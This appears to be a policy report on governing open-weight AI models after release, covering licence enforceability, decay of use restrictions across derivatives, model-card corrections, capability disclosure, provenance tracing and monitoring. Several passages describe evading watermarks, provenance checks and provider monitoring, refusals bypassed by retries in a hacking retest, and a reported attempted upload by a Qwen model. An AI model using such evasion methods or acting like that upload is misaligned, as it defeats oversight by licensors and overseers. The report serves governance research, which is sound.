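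US copyright requires a human author with creative control over the work. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the model's weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights may be excluded as purely functional.

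Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads. They argue that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas no person wrote the weights. They also doubt that weights are protected as a compilation of the training data, since licensors seldom own that data and mostly collect it automatically. The code that runs a model is probably protected, but users can switch to other code. These are predictions about how judges will reason, and a court could still find enough human choice in the training of a particular model to protect its weights.

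If the forecast is right, the word "irrevocable" matters less, because people could keep copying the weights even if the licensor withdrew the licence. Licensors would also have to rely on contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to the contract, whereas a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies without permission.

US courts readily accept online terms as a contract if users had reasonable notice of them. Meta's official Llama download page requires users to click to accept the terms, which is probably enough. But people often upload copies of models with the terms altered or missing, and at least one service has offered Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page.

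To enforce revised terms, the licensor must also show that the user agreed to the change. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a telephone company's new terms, posted on its website, didn't bind a customer who hadn't been notified. California law governs the Gemma terms, so Google would probably have to notify users of a new ban before enforcing it against them. It has no obvious way to reach someone who got the weights from another site. Recording contact details on its own download page would let it notify only the people who downloaded the weights there.

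Courts may refuse to enforce an otherwise valid contract if it recreates a right that copyright law withholds. US appeals courts disagree about when a contract does this. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court held that a simple contract between two parties doesn't conflict with copyright law in this way. In 2022, another rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google because Genius was in effect claiming control over copying.

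Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least willing to enforce bans on building competing models, but they accept that courts might enforce some narrow responsible-use terms. Courts would probably be more willing to enforce a ban on attacking computers than a ban on competing models, because it restricts harmful conduct and not copying.

As of December 2024, no licensor was known to have gone to court over such a term. Meta sent takedown notices about unofficial copies of LLaMA in March 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. People openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and no licensor sued them. The San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but under California's law on unfair business practices rather than a licence.

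No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a licensor can enforce a use restriction against someone who downloaded its weights. European courts have ruled on a related question, whether weights can contain copies of the works used in training. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court decided they can, within days of a London court deciding the opposite. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* describes another Munich ruling, of 31 July 2026, that reached the same conclusion as the first. These cases concern songs and pictures inside the weights and do not settle who owns the weights as a whole. They also give licensors a reason for caution, because a company that claimed copyright in its weights as a store of protected works would strengthen the case of everyone suing it over training data.

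### How restrictions get lost in copying

A new restriction also has to reach people who got the model through several intermediaries. Three studies of Hugging Face suggest that many of these people never even see the original terms.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from 1.6 million models into about 136,000 software projects. Across all licence types, they judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project violated the model's licence. When the model had a licence written for machine learning, which usually included use restrictions, only 0.4% of links led to a project with the same kind of licence. Most of the projects had permissive licences.

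Both figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers found the projects by searching for code that loads a model by name. Such a project may contain no weights, and anyone who runs it may download them from Hugging Face under the original licence. Its code can carry an MIT licence without changing the model's terms. The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. Under the European Commission's rules, which don't take account of licences written for AI models, the rate falls from 35.5% to 3.2%. The study shows that developers rarely repeat a model's restrictions in their own projects, but it doesn't show that they or their users break those restrictions.

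Derivative models are a better test, because a modifier who publishes one is usually redistributing altered weights. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive or share-alike ones, and modifiers most often replaced the Gemma terms with Apache 2.0 or MIT. The 85% of pairs with an unchanged licence don't show that use restrictions usually persist, because many of the parents had permissive licences without any use restrictions.

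Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, looked only at families that began with a restricted model. They started from 1,916 such models and traced 133,812 descendants. The share of descendants whose public licence information still showed a use restriction roughly followed the curve

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

where h is the number of steps from the original, such as a fine-tune followed by a compression. The curve gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

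Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a descendant. They call the point at which this share falls below 20% the "governance horizon" and place it at seven steps. The problem starts earlier than the term suggests, since the share was already down to 38% after one step. It then rose above half at some of the next few steps before falling to 9% at the seventh.

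Licence terms persist better in ordinary software than in fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues followed Python packages that depend on others with a strict share-alike licence. The average strictness of the licences fell by more than half over the first two steps of dependency, then roughly levelled off. Packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, so the original terms remain easy to find. A fine-tuned model has no such built-in record, and its maker has to restate the terms.

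Hosting platforms could fill some of the gap. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model without licence information takes on the strictest terms of its parents. The horizon stayed at seven steps until the platform enforced the rule for more than half of the affected models, because many of them had no ancestor with a usable licence. A rule requiring every model to declare its terms worked at lower levels of enforcement, and at 75% it moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average. But the simulation labelled a model as restricted if its original terms were unknown, so the label could be wrong, and some owners would have good reason to object.

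The study measures what the public can see, and Xu and colleagues stress that a legal duty may survive after its wording has disappeared. Still, the immediate problem for a licensor announcing a new ban is making it visible. Unlike a copied list, a link to the current policy shows the latest wording to anyone who follows it, but this helps only as long as people who modify the model keep the link.

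### Firms that obey anyway

Supporters of use restrictions reply that most companies follow a licence without having to be sued. In the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Danish Contractor and colleagues argue that restrictions deter misuse even without active enforcement, since the licensor could always decide to act. A licensor can also write to a user who breaks the terms, or ask a hosting platform to remove a derivative released without them. The platform may well agree, because it has its own reasons to avoid hosting unlawful material.

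A tighter licence can be useful even if it binds only companies that were never going to attack anyone, because some of them run models for thousands of customers. If an inference provider accepted a new ban on exploit development and began to filter requests, the ban would affect customers who had never read the licence. They could still download the weights, but they would then need their own hardware and some skill.

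Nobody seems to have measured how many firms behave this way. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action, but they studied everyone who publishes models, including many hobbyists with little to lose. Large providers with legal departments are probably more careful.

A licensor that can change its terms gives businesses another reason to choose a model under a permissive licence instead. A business that builds a product on a model needs to know that the licensor won't forbid the product next year.

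A licensor that wants to be able to tighten its licence after publication should write that power narrowly into the original licence. It could limit new bans to serious dangers that came to light after release, give users several months' notice and exempt security research. To give notice, it would need a download page that records users' contact details. If a model is already out under a permissive licence, the licensor can only ask users to comply with new restrictions.

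### What would settle the question

A lawsuit could answer much of this question if a licensor notified a known user of a new ban and the user kept doing the forbidden thing with weights downloaded earlier. The court would then have to decide whether the revision binds the user and whether copyright law overrides the contract. It might also have to decide whether anyone owns the weights. A decision by one US appeals court wouldn't bind the others, so the disagreement over contracts and copyright could continue until the Supreme Court took a case. Few licensors have much reason to sue, because after a defeat every other user would know that the terms are unenforceable.

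Legislators could act sooner. California's AI Transparency Act already requires some licensors to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. That duty is hard to reconcile with an irrevocable licence.

Researchers could find out much more easily whether firms obey. When a licensor next adds a ban to its use policy, they could record what the main inference providers allow on the affected models, and check again three months later. They would need to do the same for similar models whose terms hadn't changed, since providers may tighten their rules for other reasons. If most providers adopted the ban, it would be worth having even without a court ruling. If few did, the licensor would probably achieve more by sending the same companies a plain warning about what the model can do.

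## Can the documentation be corrected, and who will read the correction?

A licensor can correct its own model card in a few minutes, without anyone's consent. Reaching the people who already run the model is much harder, because few of them have a reason to read the card again.

### Where the correction appears

Hugging Face gives each model a repository, a folder that holds the weights, settings and documentation. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the model card is a text file named README.md in that folder. Anyone with permission to change the folder can edit the card in a web browser. Other people can open a pull request, a proposed edit that the owner can accept or refuse, according to Hugging Face's *Model cards now live inside each huggingface.co model repo*. For example, CAISI could have proposed adding its July 2026 findings to the GLM-5.2 card, but Z.ai would have decided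 whether to add them.

Hugging Face keeps a history of saved changes, called commits, and lets readers compare versions (*Hub documentation*). *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose history includes edits to the model card as well as changes to the model's settings. An owner can also mark one state of the folder with a tag, such as v1.0, so that users can return to it.

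The same system helps preserve old documentation. A reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that software that downloads a whole repository fetches it from one exact commit. Later edits don't alter that copy. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* lists settings for requesting a particular version and for using only files already on the machine. Engineers often lock the version so that an update can't break their product, and they can then run the model for years without seeing a revised model card.

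Editing a model's card doesn't change the cards of models derived from it. Hugging Face advises people who compress a model to upload the result to a separate repository, which has its own card, and to name the parent in the `base_model` field. Copies on other sites aren't updated by the edit either, as with the outdated Gemma terms on Ollama.

A licensor could send each derivative's owner a pull request with the correction, and Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* describes a software library that can update cards automatically. Choosing which owners to contact is harder. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that owners had left more than half of the fields for licence and method of modification empty. A licensor that can't tell whether someone compressed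 its model or retrained it can't easily judge whether the result shares a newly found ability. The researchers inferred the missing entries from settings files and tags, which raised the number of traceable chains of modification from 31,795 to 131,788. Some of these inferences will be wrong, but they are good enough for deciding whom to warn.

The hosting platform could reach more people than any licensor. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) traced 52,227 language models to 299 base models, and the 15 most used base models accounted for 86% of the total. If Hugging Face displayed a base model's notices on the page of every model derived from it, a handful of notices could cover much of the site. A notice about one release would cover less than these figures suggest, because the study groups models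 into broad families such as Llama and Bert.

### What the cards contain

Hugging Face doesn't require a card (Hugging Face's *Building a model card*). Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of all models on the site, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. The popular models do better. Of the 500 most downloaded in January 2026, Chae and colleagues counted:

| Feature | Models | Share |
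|---|---|---|
| Model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The safety results probably overstate how many cards discuss safety, because the researchers searched the cards for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" could count as discussing those risks. An earlier analysis of about 32,000 cards, cited in *RiskRAG* (2025), found actual sections on risks and limitations in 17% of all cards and 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models.

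Chae and colleagues also found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords per card. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Qwen contained relatively few. But all 500 models were already popular, so the comparison can't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones. The older figures of 39% and 17% suggest that they do. Popular models seem more likely to have a basic card, but whether the card includes more than the basics depends on the licensor's habits. Users therefore can't assume that a licensor will maintain a card carefully just because many people rely on the model.

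Vague model cards are also difficult to correct. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) found that most cards only briefly outlined the risks they mentioned, rarely gave practical advice, and often repeated the same text verbatim. Almost no discovery would contradict a card that warns only that a model "may generate harmful content", but later tests could contradict one that gives a score, a date and the test conditions.

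### How often licensors revise them

Castaño and colleagues counted 224,789 changes to README files across 380,000 models, or fewer than one per model. The count seems to include a file's creation, because a file that Hugging Face creates with each new repository had 381,570 changes, almost exactly one per model. Many of the README changes were therefore probably first uploads.

The 2024 study by Ajibode and colleagues found that 41% of changes to weight files were missing from both the version name and the documentation. If owners often fail to record their own changes to a model's weights, they are unlikely to reliably record what someone else discovers about the model.

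Most edits also seem to come in bursts. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) reports a median gap between commits of 27 minutes and an average of 52.6 days, which fits a pattern of many edits around the upload followed by a long period without changes. These figures don't distinguish a new safety warning from a corrected typo, so it is unknown how often licensors document newly found capabilities. In the cases from 2023 to 2026 described earlier, no licensor is known to have amended a model card because of an outsider's finding.

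Companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and respond to dangerous abilities, are a useful comparison. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% if vague mentions count. They missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Language models did the first round of coding and Zhu checked only part of it individually, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

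Zhu recommends that companies list each change. A full comparison of two texts shows every changed word but not which changes matter. Hugging Face already provides the comparison, so the licensor needs to add a dated list of changes at the top of the model card.

### The route from finder to licensor

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and allows enough time to deal with it before publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces this practice back about 30 years and proposes a counterpart for AI models. By the time attackers read about a software flaw, users can usually install a fix, but a licensor has no equivalent fix for weights that people have already downloaded. A waiting period still helps, mainly because it gives inference providers time to add filters and software maintainers time to repair the flaws that the model would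 find.

The finder first needs somewhere to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting channels, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Each company's form covered only its own systems, and the survey found little evidence that companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the problem.

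None of the 12 channels belongs to Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the best available survey doesn't cover the licensors behind most of the 2026 discoveries. These companies may still have ways to receive reports, since the researchers chose prominent channels and consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

FLARE-AI is the researchers' own reporting system. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The system can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The person reporting chooses the recipients, or downloads the report and handles it alone. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, an approach drawn from a 2025 proposal also led by Longpre. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar way to route reports, in which Meta could subscribe to all reports tagged "Llama 3.3" and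 a government agency to all those tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

Tags would suit open-weight models because inference providers and downstream modifiers could subscribe to them too. But a tag for the original model won't reach developers who never recorded that their model was derived from it. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning.

A form designed for reporting flaws may also not cover a new ability. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. If a licensor has set no limit on hacking ability, it can reply that a model found to be better at hacking violates no policy. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) recommends that developers invite reports of dangerous abilities, assign staff to check them, and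 publish their response times. Someone who knows when to expect an answer has less reason to go public first.

### When a warning advertises the ability

A notice that tells defenders what a model can do also tells attackers which model to download. Suppose that D defenders would act on the notice and each would prevent an amount of harm b. Suppose also that A attackers would use the ability if they knew about it, each doing harm h, and that a share q of them already know or will soon find out. The notice does more good than harm if

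D·b > (1 − q)·A·h

If 200 defenders each prevent one unit of harm and 50 attackers each cause ten (invented figures), publishing is better when q is above 60%. Below that, the licensor should first warn defenders privately.

Nobody can measure q exactly, but the licensor can ask whether the finder has published the discovery or is about to. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for setting priorities, yet only two of the 12 reporting channels, CERT's and Google's, asked for it. Semgrep and CAISI had already published their findings on GLM-5.2, so Z.ai hid little from attackers by staying silent, though some of the model's users may never have heard about the findings.

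The people who can reduce the harm from a new capability should hear about it first. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a government office that would receive reports and pass the serious ones to those people before the public learns of them. For a hacking ability, they would include the national cybersecurity agency, the main inference providers and the maintainers of exposed software. For a biological ability, they would include health agencies and companies that make DNA to order.

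The proposal dates from June 2024 and assumes an American coordinator. Chinese and American licensors might each reasonably hesitate to give the other country's government early notice of an offensive capability. Sending the warning to several countries' agencies at once would reduce the advantage to any one of them, but it would also make a leak more likely.

**A public notice** can omit the prompts, scaffolding and training examples and still describe the ability, the affected versions, the score, the cost and who confirmed the result. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 reported the number of attack steps completed and the token budget, which is enough to judge the risk without instructions for reproducing the attack. Omitting the method protects much less when the method is as simple as Semgrep's was with GLM-5.2.

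The first argument for full publication is that other researchers can't check a result they can't reproduce. Cohere published only one trace of Qwen3.8's attempted upload, and critics still dispute what it means. People who modify the model may also need the method to test their own versions. Private warnings favour large companies, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines is unlikely to receive one. In software, the prospect of publication also pushes vendors to fix their products.

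That last point is much weaker for open weights, because public pressure can produce a corrected card or a safer next version but can't fix the copies already in use. The need for verification is a better argument, though an independent tester such as AISI could verify the result by repeating the experiment privately. Finders should publish the full method for harmless abilities, and they have little reason to withhold a method that is already widely known. If a dangerous ability depends on an unusual method, the finder should publish the result and share the method only with testers and defenders who need it.

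### A model notice

This example concerns an invented model, Heron 9B, and its ability to transpose folk tunes, which means rewriting them in a different key.

| Item | Notice of 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding | Heron 9B transposes written folk tunes more reliably than its card suggested. The card reported 31% correct on one attempt. With up to 20 attempts and a program that checks each answer, the model gets 79% right. |
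| Affected versions | Version 1.1. Version 1.0 scored 22% on the same test. The download page lists the digital fingerprint of each affected file. |
| Evidence | A music teacher reported the result after testing 200 tunes. Heron's developers repeated the test on 100 new tunes, and the model got 79 right. |
| Confidence | High that the ability is real. The success rate on similar tunes is probably between 70% and 86%. Nobody has tested tunes that change metre. |
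| Derivatives | Copies compressed to 8 bits probably share the ability, since one scored 76 out of 100. Smaller copies and merged models are untested. |
| Advice | Anyone who rejected the model for this task should test it again. Keep the checking program, because the model still fails on about one tune in five. |
| Change to the card | The music section now gives both scores and the number of attempts. |
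| Method | The prompts and the checking program are on the download page. |

For a dangerous ability, the last row would instead name the organisation that holds the method and state who may ask for it.

The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and Hugging Face already uses such codes to identify the files it stores. Users can check the fingerprint to confirm that they have the original file, but it can't identify a compressed copy, whose contents are different, so the row on derivatives has to cover compressed copies. Chae and colleagues' proposed card also requires anyone who retrains or redistributes a model to update or replace the safety information, because the original results apply only to the version the licensor tested.

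### Testing whether notices change behaviour

Chae and colleagues acknowledge evidence that mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform the people they are meant to help. They reply that readers of model cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. This is a fair answer for an inference provider with its own engineers, but less so for a hobbyist who installs a compressed model through an app and never sees the card.

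One proposal is to track misuse of models with better and worse documentation, and to run controlled experiments on developers. The tracking results would be hard to interpret, since licensors who write careful model cards probably take other precautions too. An experiment on a hosting platform would give a clearer answer.

When a licensor next announces a harmless discovery like the one about Heron, Hugging Face could send the notice immediately to a random half of the owners of derivative models and to the other half three months later. Researchers would randomize by owner rather than by model, because one person may maintain dozens of models. They would record how many owners in each group updated their model cards or retested their models. If 10% would do so without a notice and 15% with one, the experiment would need about 690 owners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

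The researchers should also ask the main inference providers whether they saw the notice and what they changed, since one provider may reach more people than thousands of derivative pages. If the owners of derivative models ignored the notice but providers acted on it, licensors would do better to keep a contact list of providers than to send thousands of pull requests. If neither group responded, a corrected card would still help people choosing a model for the first time, but licensors couldn't count on it to protect people already using one.

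## How much can be seen of a model after its weights are public?

A licensor that has corrected its model card will want to know whether anyone is misusing the newly discovered ability, and whether the model has others. The second question is much easier to answer because testing a model requires only the weights, which anyone can download, while seeing how people use it requires access to the machines that run it. The weights also stay the same, so a tester in 2028 can examine exactly the file that the licensor published in 2026.

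The licensor can see almost nothing of how its model is used, and Tse and colleagues add that it can't trace a known case of misuse to its source either. Platforms, providers and incident databases each have some information about use.

### Downloads and family trees

Hosting platforms have the widest view of a released model, and much of what they see is available for free. Hugging Face shows each model's total downloads but not how the total has changed over time, so Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) had to record the totals every day from September 2024 for *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*. They found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of all downloads. Among 4,121 base models, 52 accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned versions.

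Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. An inference provider can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated test system may download the same file every night. The counts also miss copies shared through other sites. Early counts predict later downloads poorly. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to project that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That is about 520 million a month, roughly 170 times the figure that Casper and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120b.

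Hugging Face also lets uploaders name the model they started from, and Laufer and colleagues used these declarations to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, 13 of them compressed copies and 5 fine-tuned versions. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned versions. A warning sent only to the owners of the 18 direct derivatives would have left out most of the derivatives.

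The trees contain only models that people publish and label. Someone who fine-tunes Granite for fraud has no reason to upload the result, and an uploader can leave the parent's name blank or enter a false one.

Ajibode and colleagues could infer some missing labels from settings files in the repository, because people who adapt a model often remove general settings, such as the one that controls how random its output is, and add settings for the new task or for compression. With the inferred labels included, fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at about 57% of the traceable chains, and the researchers concluded that owners had substantially under-reported it. This helps a tester decide where to look, because fine-tuning can add abilities and compression rarely does. The method probably works less well on dishonest owners than on careless ones, because settings files are easy to edit.

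### Testing whether one model descends from another

It is easier to relabel a model than to disguise its weights. Training starts from random numbers, and the finished model keeps traces of them. Two models that were started separately should therefore be no more similar than expected by chance, while a fine-tuned copy stays close to its parent.

A simple test measures the similarity between corresponding parts of two models. It then shuffles the order of one model's internal units many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If b of n shuffles give a similarity at least as high as the original comparison, the test's p-value is

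p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

When none of 999 shuffles is as close as the original, p is 0.001, so two unrelated models would produce such a result about once in a thousand comparisons.

Comparing two particular models takes little computation, according to Casper and colleagues, so a licensor can check whether a popular model is an unlabelled copy of its own. Mapping how all the models on a platform are related is far harder, because the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied form about 1.7 trillion possible pairs. Even methods that skip most of these pairs would need millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be added each day.

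False matches would also accumulate. Suppose a platform compared each upload with the 52 base models behind most fine-tuned versions and accepted one false alarm per thousand comparisons. A thousand unrelated uploads would then produce about 52 false matches. With a stricter limit, the test would need more shuffles and would miss more real descendants.

Existing methods deal mainly with models with one parent. They handle merged models badly and don't show how much each parent contributed. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can copy an ability without copying any weights. Someone who modifies a model can also alter its weights to hide where they came from. Most existing methods need the weights of both the parent and the suspected descendant, so they can't identify a model that its owner offers only as a service. Casper and colleagues mention one newer method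 that doesn't need access to the weights, which could help with distillation and with models offered only as a service.

### Marks in weights and outputs

A licensor can instead add a watermark before release. In the best-known kind, the software that picks each word of the model's text slightly favours certain words, and a detector designed for that pattern can find it in a long enough passage. This works when a company runs its own model, but someone who has downloaded the weights controls the software that picks the words and can switch the watermark off.

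Other marks are in the weights themselves. Some methods train the model to behave in an unusual way that the licensor can recognise, and others add a faint pattern of noise across the weights. Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (removing less important weights) can make current marks on text undetectable. Some marks in weights have resisted deliberate removal, but distillation or a combination of alterations can defeat them. Researchers have no standard test of whether marks survive ordinary combinations of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning.

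Even a durable mark in a piece of text would identify only the model, not the person who used it, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same file. A licensor could mark each download differently, but users could then no longer compare their file with a single published fingerprint, and a copy that someone had passed on would still carry the first downloader's mark.

The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both can be useful even though people can evade them. It expects the main obstacle to be getting hosting platforms to adopt the methods. There is little sign that licensors have adopted them. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of 16 models that were either widely downloaded or commonly used for deepfakes, and found no mention of tracing measures. Some licensors may have used such measures without reporting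 them.

### Logs and incident reports

Inference providers have the best view of how a model is used, because their customers' requests pass through their machines. Their logs could show whether requests for help with exploits rose after CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2, but the licensor usually can't see those logs.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review written for CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, examines why such information is hard to obtain. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. Logs may contain personal data that a provider can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't always make logs anonymous, since timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities can identify its user. A provider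 can publish summaries instead, but less detailed summaries reveal less about rare kinds of misuse.

Collecting the logs also costs money, because a service that runs on many machines stores its records in many places, and someone has to combine and interpret them. Workshop participants said that many organisations don't monitor for violations of their terms of service.

The logs that exist are a biased sample, because a criminal who expects a provider to close their account has a reason to run the model on their own hardware. If misuse falls at the main providers, it may have moved to places that keep no logs.

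A licensor that also sells access to its model can check its own logs for misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest inferring how people use downloaded copies from abuse on comparable hosted systems. If a licensor's customers start splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests, people who run the weights themselves have probably learned the same technique. The licensor can discover new methods of misuse this way at little extra cost, but not how common they are outside its own service.

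Incident databases can record harm wherever the model ran, but only if someone noticed and reported it. One participant in the NIST workshops observed that these records depend heavily on news coverage. Each database uses its own criteria, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. Some harms are also spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case stands out. Open-weight models add a further problem, because a victim of AI-written fraud can rarely tell which model wrote the messages, let alone whether someone had modified it.

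### What NIST and Meta concede about open weights

The NIST review says little about open-weight models. It lists their downstream effects as a barrier to monitoring and quotes a participant who called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Rao and colleagues left the spread of models outside their scope, and they collected opinions and published arguments rather than measurements. The review is therefore good evidence that specialists regard monitoring as immature, but it doesn't show how much use goes unmonitored.

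The review also does not settle how to design a monitoring programme. Participants asked who should monitor and who should act on a finding, and complained that outside evaluations are often done only once. When NIST (2026) announced the review in March, it listed how often to monitor among the unanswered questions. One paper in the review raises the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when testers should stop.

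Meta faces the same problem because it is publishing weights again. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes Meta's release of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, alongside a media campaign in which Mark Zuckerberg called for American open models to be the best in the world. Meta applies the same safety standards to open and closed releases of its most advanced models, but its options after release differ greatly between the two.

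Tse and colleagues cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as an example of developers acknowledging that methods for monitoring open releases are underdeveloped. Meta's commitments are consistent with that. The company promises to watch for malicious hacking "across our products", which doesn't cover a copy on somebody else's server. It tests open models more extensively before release, including with worst-case fine-tuning.

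Meta also promises to update its published risk report promptly if circumstances change enough to alter the assessment. Its examples are a major incident and a move from closed to open release. An outsider's discovery could also qualify, but Meta would first have to hear about it and agree that it mattered.

### Objections to closer watching

Some people download weights so that nobody can watch how they use the model. Tse and colleagues list private and offline use among the main benefits of openness, because sensitive data can stay where it is. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a government can use a foreign model without revealing its work to the developer.

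Built-in reporting would undermine both. It would also create a security risk, since a channel that sends usage data to the licensor could carry other data too. Cohere's report of a single attempted upload by a Qwen model caused international alarm. Users who control the software could also remove the reporting function, and attackers would be the first to do so.

The objection also applies, less strongly, to monitoring by providers. Security researchers send requests that look much like attackers' requests, so a provider that passed every suspicious request to a licensor or a government would report many of the people it most wants to help.

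Monitoring can be defended on large commercial services, where some of it is normal anyway. Providers already process users' requests and could publish the number of cases of each kind of misuse without identifying anyone. Customers who want complete privacy could still run the model themselves. Monitoring private machines would take privacy from the law-abiding majority, while the few dangerous users would evade it. Retesting the model avoids most of this conflict between monitoring and privacy because it requires no information about users.

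### The UK retest of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is a good example of what outsiders can learn from published weights. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It didn't use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, so neither company could watch or restrict the tests.

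The easiest 18 of the 70 short tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually require more than ten years in the field. The institute left out 26 of its tasks to compare the results with those of older models. It also tested models on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when it was released.

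The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but a few more attempts got past the refusal. The tests were also cheap. At the licensors' advertised prices, one attempt at a network attack with 100 million tokens cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus.

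UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' capabilities and says that its results probably underestimate them slightly. It has no measurement to support "slightly". The harness results from earlier in 2026 suggest that the underestimate could be larger, especially on long attacks. The institute can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or loses track of its plan, and a better harness might fix the second problem.

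The study covered two original models and no derivatives, and tested only hacking. Its account of the frontier was also soon out of date. Six days later, the joint British and American assessment put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. K3 still trailed the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Three weeks after that, GLM-5.3 overtook K3 on the same test, according to Z.ai's own scores.

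### A retesting programme

A permanent programme would repeat such tests on a schedule and after certain events. This is affordable because downloads are concentrated in relatively few models, but download counts are a poor guide to danger. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was one that detects explicit images. A version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed could be far more dangerous with only a few hundred downloads. The programme should therefore choose some models because they are widely used and others because they are highly capable.

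Suppose that 50 of the 249 models that account for 80% of downloads are general language models capable enough to be worth testing. The programme tests those 50 and the ten most capable open-weight models, regardless of downloads. It also tests two derivatives of each of those ten, the most downloaded fine-tuned version and one with refusals removed, and 20 other derivatives chosen at random. This makes 100 models if none is counted twice.

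Compressed copies usually share their parent's abilities, so testing one or two per family is enough. Fine-tuned and merged models deserve more attention. The family trees and inferred labels can help testers find them. Casper and colleagues warn that large-scale testing is still an unsolved problem, particularly when the tests include fine-tuning.

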